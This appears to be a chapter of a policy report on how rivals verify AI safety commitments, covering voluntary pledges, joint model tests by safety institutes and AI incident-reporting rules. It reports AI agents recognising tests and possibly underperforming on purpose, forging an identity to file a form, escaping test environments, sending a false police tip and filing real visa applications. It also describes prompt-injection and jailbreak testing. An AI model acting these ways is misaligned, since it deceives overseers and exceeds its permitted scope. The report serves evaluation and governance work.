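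These companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams before release, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures, and study the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared the two documents in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) and found much in common. But the Chinese text sets no thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments and no deadline for companies to publish a framework. A foreign reader can learn from it that DeepSeek says it tests its models, but not what test result would lead DeepSeek to withhold a model.

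DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a few weeks after signing. The accompanying paper described the model's abilities in detail but gave almost no safety results. The revised version that *Nature* published that September, after peer review, came with a safety evaluation. The referees may have done more than the commitments to bring about this disclosure, though DeepSeek could have been planning the evaluation anyway.

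Chinese developers disclose a lot to their own government. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the public, and the assessment focuses heavily on political and other prohibited content. Foreign governments and companies do not see the files, so Chinese regulation does little to replace the missing public reports for them.

Some people in the Chinese industry want better verification. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led international body, calls for coordinated checks to compare companies' safety commitments and track whether they are kept. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The report also assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, and finds most of them weaker on testing and verification than on setting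 up institutions. Its summary of what governments should do next includes no procedure for foreigners to check a Chinese company or for Chinese experts to check an American one.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over a broken promise concerns the timing of a safety report. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. Within days it offered the model free to users of its chatbot, but it had not published a system card (Google calls them model cards). Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, including with adversarial red teams.

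Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It did not mention the framework Google had published under the Seoul commitments. Critics called the card sparse, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, saw signs of a race to the bottom on transparency. At the end of April, Google added results from its tests for dangerous abilities. In these tests, the model did not reach any of the framework's critical levels, but it did reach an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

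In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5.

The critics' case is stronger under the 2023 White House promise, which covered reports on "all new significant model public releases". Millions of people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the promise made no exception for experimental releases. The Seoul text calls for public transparency about how a company applies its framework but does not require a report with each model. Neither document sets a deadline, so Google could publish a month after release and still say, with some justification, that it had kept its promises.

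The delay still mattered because, for a month, people outside Google were using the model or competing with it without knowing that it had triggered the company's own safety alert. A rival deciding in early April how much testing its next model needed could not have used a report published on April 28. A rule to prevent this would be easy to write. It would require a system card on the day the public gets access, whatever the company calls the release.

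### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its eleven broad actions largely overlap with the White House promises. The OECD turned the code, which companies did not sign, into a questionnaire, tested it with volunteers in 2024, and opened it to all developers in February 2025. The OECD posts each participating organisation's written answers on a public website, and organisations are expected to update them every year.

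The questions fall into seven groups:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and secures its systems;
- what it publishes about its models;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it marks AI-made content;
- what safety research it funds;
- how it uses AI for wider human benefit.

Every company answers the same questions, so it is easy to see when one has skipped a question. But the answers are free text, so one company can describe its testing methods in three pages while another writes a single sentence saying that it takes testing seriously. The OECD doesn't score the answers or check whether they are true.

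The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covers reports from 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports, as did a private school in South Korea and a large group of Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not report in the first round. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so its companies had little reason to report to either.

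According to the OECD, many of the organisations were developing more sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, such as adversarial testing and using AI tools to study how models behave. Large technology companies were ahead, especially in assessing risks to society. Few organisations apart from some of those companies used watermarks or similar techniques to mark AI-made content. The OECD also found that developers increasingly saw value in telling one another how they manage risk.

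These findings describe what companies say they do, but they are still useful to a small developer looking for ideas or an official who wants to know normal practice before writing a rule. The OECD can at least read all the reports and publish an analysis, which the support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention has no mandate to do with the convention's yearly returns.

Anthropic's report illustrates how this format gives readers only limited grounds for trust. It refers them to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, described above, under which staff test new models for dangerous abilities and strengthen safeguards as those abilities grow. Readers learn roughly when the procedure applies and what kind of danger it is meant to catch, and a competitor could copy it. But readers can't tell how much time the testers had with a model, how hard they tried to elicit its most dangerous behavior,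 how close a result came to the threshold, or whether a manager overruled anyone. Those details would distinguish a careful developer from one that only describes its procedures well.

A yearly report also suits a company's governance, which may stay the same for a year, better than its models, because frontier developers now release several a year. The questionnaire covers the organisation, so a reader who wants to know about a particular model still needs its system card.

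### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies wrote much of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the signing lunch, and that Huang and officials helped shape the text.

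Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had signed in 2023 and at Seoul. xAI joined the new White House scheme but had never joined the 2023 one.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

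The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The clause on break-ins followed several incidents earlier that year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their tests.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties, and the original text had no penalties or dates. The Accord says that governments might later turn its steps into law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

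Dates followed on 3 December, when the six companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs this task force, which had begun work in October by telling AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed:

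| By | Steps for each company |
|---|---|
| the end of 2026 | set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| the end of January 2027 | adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

The wording for the last step is weaker than for the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. The board is due to review compliance by the same day that the minimum standards must exist, so the first review is unlikely to include evidence of how well the controls work. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing.

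Even so, the outside auditor is a useful addition, because none of the three earlier schemes required anyone outside a company to check its controls as a whole. In the two-developer game, an outside check made B's report convincing. An auditor with access to staff, test records and unreleased models could answer the questions that a Hiroshima report leaves unanswered.

The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it or show it to the government. If the reports stay private, rivals will know only that a company has hired an auditor. All six companies have promised to do that, so it won't show which of them are careful. Nuclear peer reviews are also confidential, but chief executives find out how their plants compare with others. The Accord provides for the six companies to meet about standards but gives them no right to see one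 another's results.

The company also chooses the auditor, which has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. The Accord, as reported, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not specify what they must be allowed to see. Each auditor could publish a short statement of what it examined, what it was not allowed to see and whether it found serious faults. This would reveal few secrets and help outsiders considerably.

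Critics of the Accord mostly had a broader complaint. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. That is probably too strong, since audits can find faults that a company then wants to fix. But his point about the race is hard to dismiss. On the day he signed, Trump described AI as a contest with China that would have a winner, a loser and no second place. Developers who believe that would race even against a rival that had done very well in an audit.

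## Joint model tests by government institutes and rival companies

In a common test, two governments or two rival companies agree on a set of tasks, run them separately and compare scores. Other people can repeat the result, unlike that of a private audit under the White House Accord. If a developer claims that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with fraud, a rival can check the claim by running the same requests. A result of 97% would support the claim, while 80% would give the rival a specific discrepancy to ask about.

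A common test can thus provide the outside check that developer A needed in the two-developer game.

This only works if both sides measure the same thing. When two scores differ, the cause may be the model or any of the testers' own choices, so they have to match:

- the exact version of the model, including whether the tester ran a compressed copy and on whose computers;
- the prompt, including any worked examples or instructions to reason step by step;
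- the tools the model can use, and how much text it may produce;
- the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough or the average counts;
- the "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are;
- the grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model;
- the language.

Government testers have learned how much these choices matter mostly by getting different answers from one another.

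### Same model, different scores

In November 2024, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models) from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In the weeks before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had published the model's weights, so all three could test the same model. The institutes wanted to study the testing process rather than the model, so they chose public tests on which good models already scored well, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

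On a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their staff exchanged code and logs, reviewed the model's answers together, and traced the gap to different limits on the length of its reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If Singapore had published only its first figure, readers would have thought the model made more than two and a half times as many mistakes as it did.

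The second test consisted of questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage did not answer. The American team measured a score of 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. This time the gap came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The American team had spent longer improving its prompt and had asked the model to reason first, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Both approaches are reasonable. A basic prompt is closer to what an ordinary user types, but a test for dangerous abilities should use the best prompt the testers can find, because a determined attacker will look for one too.

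The institutes discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results. Both would make it harder to run several versions of a test and publish only the most convenient one.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

Singapore led a second exercise, which the network first reported in June 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The United States was not among the nine. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged whether each answer was acceptable.

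On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Privacy was an exception, with weaker safeguards in English than in other languages. Vij and colleagues call the models A and B in the results without revealing which is which, so the 11-point gap doesn't show whether Google or Mistral is more careful. NASA's anonymous aviation reports have the same drawback.

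Another AI model graded every answer, and people then graded them again. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader passed the answer because of the warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader passed the answer, but the human grader failed it.

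People's judgements also depended on where they were. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt written to get the model to infringe copyright was a harmless request there.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as reading files or sending messages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. The same nine participants joined, again without the United States.

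In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, each of two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Still others were vague or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a request to publish a list of messages, one of which contained a password. On average, one agent passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%, both well below the scores for conversation in the previous exercise.

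These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it, and in English the agents failed in some way to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An incompetent agent could therefore get the same score as a harmful one. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of task, which would help distinguish the two.

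Grading was also harder. Depending on the language, human graders disagreed with one AI grader on 15 to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23 to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

In the other part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set mattered most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no clear effect, and a higher temperature lowered one model's scores but not the other's. Repeating the test mattered more than these three changes. On the easier set, each model solved about half the puzzles (57% for one, 49% for the other) on some of its ten attempts but not on others. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved after any success in ten attempts will therefore report a much more capable model than one who averages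 the attempts.

Doubling the amount of text the models could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), hardly helped. That result has not lasted. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. Newer models make better use of the extra budget, so institutes cannot permanently settle which settings matter.

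Some agents also noticed that they were in a test. One created a fake identity and used it to submit a government form, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, the graders found at least two cases of agents noticing the test for one model and five for the other, often because the simulated tools looked artificial. By April 2026, an agent inside one of AISI's sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred who was operating it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or do worse on purpose if it is trying to hide an ability. Two institutes running the same test would then reach the same wrong conclusion.

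### When is a gap a disagreement?

Suppose two institutes each test the same model on 200 prompts. One finds 8 unsafe answers (4%) and the other 18 (9%). The gap is 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two proportions is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 9.8 points, so this barely counts as a disagreement. A stricter calculation that does not rely on the normal approximation gives about a 7% chance of a gap this large even if the two set-ups were identical, which most statisticians would not treat as a finding.

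If each institute used 1,000 prompts, the margin would fall to about 2.1 points, but distinguishing 4% from 5% would take about 3,300 prompts each. The exercise with agents had only 156 tasks per language. Seah and colleagues point out that a difference of two percentage points there amounts to about three tasks.

Institutes that use the same 200 prompts can learn more by comparing answers one by one. If the second institute's 18 unsafe answers include all 8 that the first institute found, the two disagree on ten prompts, and only the second found those ten answers unsafe. If the differences were random, a split that lopsided would occur once in 512 times. The same five-point gap is then strong evidence that something about the two set-ups differs. Published averages can't show this, so the institutes have to show each other every result, as the three did in 2024.

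The margin of error accounts only for chance, however. If one institute's grader always accepts answers that start with a warning, testing 10,000 prompts will shrink the margin of error but leave the figure wrong. Graders disagreed on almost a fifth of the Japanese answers, so differences in grading alone could easily produce a five-point gap.

### The network in 2026

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

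China has never been a member of the network. A group of Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it does not take part in the network's exercises. The United States and China plan to exchange testing practices outside the network. In a February statement about the network, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promised to keep advocating for American interests as well as for good measurement (CAISI, 2026). Other members presumably also promote their own countries' interests, though less openly, and a Chinese reader would have reason to keep this in mind when the network publishes a score.

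The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to make different testers' results easier to compare. It covers most of what went wrong in 2024, including the choice of settings, prompts and scoring rules, and the records that testers should keep. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance leaves out tests of agents, red teaming and the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run the simpler tests, and they plan further guidance for agents, which now account for many of the most serious worries. Meanwhile, some members work in pairs, as South Korea and Singapore did for the Singapore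 AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

The Seoul meeting also discussed what testers should publish. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods, but withholding hacking tasks, details of successful jailbreaks, and test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Publishing this material could help attackers, and the questions could end up in training data. Withholding it is sensible, but rivals then cannot rerun the tests they would most like to check and have to trust the institute that ran them.

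### A Chinese model in an Anglo-American test

Britain and the United States have tested models together since late 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after Moonshot released the model.

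One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the strongest models had finished it in six and seven.

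The difference between one success in ten and six in ten is not decisive, because two equally able models would produce a gap at least that wide about 6% of the time. The step counts and the ExploitBench results also show Kimi K3 behind, so the overall finding is still convincing, but the size of the gap is less certain. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and CAISI gives Kimi K3's overall score a wider margin of error than the others.

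ExploitBench is public, and Moonshot planned to publish its model's weights later that month, so a Chinese institute could repeat the tests of that model. But the testers used versions of the American models with the safeguards off, which the public cannot get. A Chinese official who suspected the institutes of favouring the American models, or of exaggerating their abilities, would therefore have no way to check.

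### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those for four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

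| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | best of all the models, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

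Anthropic looked for a wider range of bad behaviour. According to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the company found no egregious misalignment in any model, though all the models did worrying things in some simulations. On most measures, o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, especially at refusing harmful requests.

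A company that tests a rival has a commercial reason to find fault. Both companies nevertheless published results in which the rival's model beat their own, and those are more believable than the results that favored the tester. OpenAI's staff also saw their models tested in ways they had not designed, including on unusual subjects such as whistleblowing.

OpenAI rightly warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's. For the test on conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers found conversations in which OpenAI's own models failed, then replayed them to Claude, so Claude's narrow lead may only show that it has different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI's staff accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

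The results also came late. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so the published comparison covered models that the company was already replacing. The exercise did not include GPT-5 or any unreleased model.

Relations between the companies were poor at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that in the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. It is encouraging that two companies in open dispute could test each other's models. But neither was obliged to do so again, and either could have ended the testing by withdrawing access.

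### AILuminate, an industry benchmark

Cross-testing in pairs does not scale well, since six developers would need 15 pairings, each with its own tests. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so one body can use it to test every developer's models in the same way. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024.

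Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, hate, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. A group of AI models classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. MLCommons then compares the system's share of unsafe answers with that of a reference set of openly available models and awards one of five grades. A system gets "Good" if its share is 0.5 to 1.5 times that of the reference set, and "Excellent" only if fewer than one in a thousand of its answers are unsafe.

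The official test uses 12,000 prompts, so sampling error is small. A measured rate of 4% has a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. The broad grades also discourage readers from making too much of tiny differences. The AI graders can still make systematic errors, as the institutes found when they used 400 of the AILuminate prompts in their ten-language exercise.

MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the other half secret, because published tests leak into training data. A model that has seen the questions can score well without the ability or safeguards the test is meant to measure. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of the school mathematics test that the three institutes would use that autumn. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading ones barely dropped.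 Readers therefore can't tell from a single public score which models' results are inflated.

Keeping the prompts secret only partly solves the problem. To test a model that runs on the developer's own servers, MLCommons has to send the prompts there, and the developer could in principle save them. MLCommons also has several large AI companies as members and grades some of their models. These companies share an interest in the benchmark being respected, but each also has an interest in it being easy.

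AILuminate mostly measures whether a chatbot declines to give a harmful answer to a single request. That is useful to a bank choosing a customer-service system, but a rival developer or a government would learn little from it about whether an agent could break into a company's network, which the British institute's simulations measure.

### How quickly a test expires

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By the time the institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, four closed models had done so. The British institute was already building harder simulations with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

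Experts spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

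The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than the designers had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and the public versions of the models have safeguards that should block such work. The test was still useful as an outside check on a developer's claim. OpenAI had disclosed that it gave both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and AISI said that the results of its own secret test supported this unflattering rating.

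Zero Energy will be much less useful for the next comparison. If a rival's next model also scores 12 out of 12, the test will not show whether it is as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra or far more so. A developer can no longer cite failure on The Last Ones as a sign that its model is safe to release with light safeguards, since even an open-weight model has completed it.

The institute can build another simulation, but five months is a long time when developers release several models a year. The network's joint exercises are even slower, because ten members have to agree on tasks, translations and graders. If rival governments spent a year negotiating a common test of dangerous abilities, the leading models might well have beaten it before the governments agreed on it.

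## Common definitions, databases and a proposed cross-border pilot for AI incidents

Governments that want to know what has gone wrong with AI in one another's countries depend on what people recorded at the time, because an accident can't be rerun the way a test can when two institutes get different scores for the same model and want to find out why. Those records mostly contain what the rules ask for.

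Suppose that in each of two countries, AI systems cause harm ten times in a year and nearly cause harm another 90 times. One government collects only reports of actual harm and receives ten. The other also collects reports of near misses and receives 100. A pooled database would contain 110 reports for 200 events, and the second country would look ten times as dangerous because its government asked for more. A government that expects others to read its figures this way has a reason to collect fewer reports.

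*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of AI incidents now in use. Most definitions written for laws and policy require actual harm, while several independent databases also accept events that could have caused harm.

### What each law counts

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

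The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but sets a higher bar. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report these incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. The code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

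| Rule | What a company reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | serious incidents with high-risk systems | national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | the EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "without undue delay" |
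| California, SB 53 | critical safety incidents | the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | critical safety incidents | the state government | 72 hours |
| US guidance, October 2026 | control incidents and near misses | NIST, the NSA and CISA | voluntary |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

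- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm (the law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident);
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

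Only the deception clause covers incidents in which no harm has occurred, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Theft of even the most dangerous model's weights would not meet the definition until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. If an incident of any of these kinds poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

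The definition in an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, so a company covered by both laws can write one report and send it to both states within three days. Different definitions are harder for a company to handle than different deadlines, which it can always satisfy by meeting the shortest one.

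The deadlines also run from when a company discovers an incident, which can be long after it happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected it only in late September. A 15-day deadline would not have shortened that two-month delay. A developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report, and may never have to report the incidents it fails to detect.

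### The American guidance on control incidents

In October 2026 three American agencies published a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, which handles electronic intelligence, and CISA, which works on the security of civilian networks and infrastructure.

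The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the limits its operator set on the task or undermines the operator's means of overseeing the agent. The action counts even if it affects no one outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

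A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is an information system or the data in it, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative. But an agent can cause a control incident without necessarily attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment. If a thief steals model weights, that is only a cybersecurity incident, because the model did nothing.

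This distinction matters because governments might use their existing channels for reporting cyberattacks to report AI failures, and some of those failures would not fit. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications over several months. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised.

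The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The agencies judge a near miss by how close it came to a loss of control, whereas most laws judge it by how close it came to harm. An agent that escapes its test and does no damage is therefore an incident under the American guidance but at most a near miss under a definition like the OECD's. Two governments that agree to share near misses could still send each other different kinds of event.

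The ten practices cover, in order, preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The last three are telling affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Companies should also keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before letting the agents run again.

Each company sets its own criteria for how severe an incident is, and the agencies leave common severity scores for future work. AI therefore has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's seven-level scale. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists basic tasks that remain, including sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities more clearly.

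Hoefer also points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Voluntary guidance cannot grant immunity from a lawsuit, so a careful company lawyer may well advise sending a short report or none.

### One harmless break-in under each set of rules

In an invented case, a Californian developer large enough for all these laws to cover it tests an unreleased agent on a hacking puzzle inside a closed network. The agent finds a gap in the set-up, reaches the internet and guesses the password to a server belonging to a small Dutch delivery firm. It looks through a list of file names for eight minutes, finds nothing that helps with the puzzle, and leaves without copying or changing anything. The developer notices the intrusion three days later.

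| Rule | Does the developer have something to report? |
|---|---|
| OECD definition | not an incident, but probably a hazard (the definition creates no duty to report) |
| EU, Article 73 | no: there was no serious harm, and the agent is not a high-risk system on the market |
| EU, Article 55 | probably not, though it might count as a serious breach under the code of practice |
| California and New York | no, unless the agent deceived the developer |
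| US guidance | yes, if the break-in was "significant" |

Small changes to the case would change the answers. If the agent had altered its logs to hide what it had done, the deception clause in California and New York might apply, because the test was about hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the agent had followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in its files, the American agencies would not treat the break-in as primarily a control incident. If a monitor had cut the connection just before the agent logged in, the event would be a control near miss. The company could report it voluntarily, but none of the laws would require it to do so.

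The unauthorized access to the delivery firm's server is a cybersecurity incident under NIST's existing definition, but the firm sees only a successful login from an unfamiliar address. If it reports this to the Dutch authorities while the developer tells Washington about an escaped agent, each government will have only part of the information about the same event. They could link the two reports if both recorded the time and the network address, and if someone were allowed to compare them.

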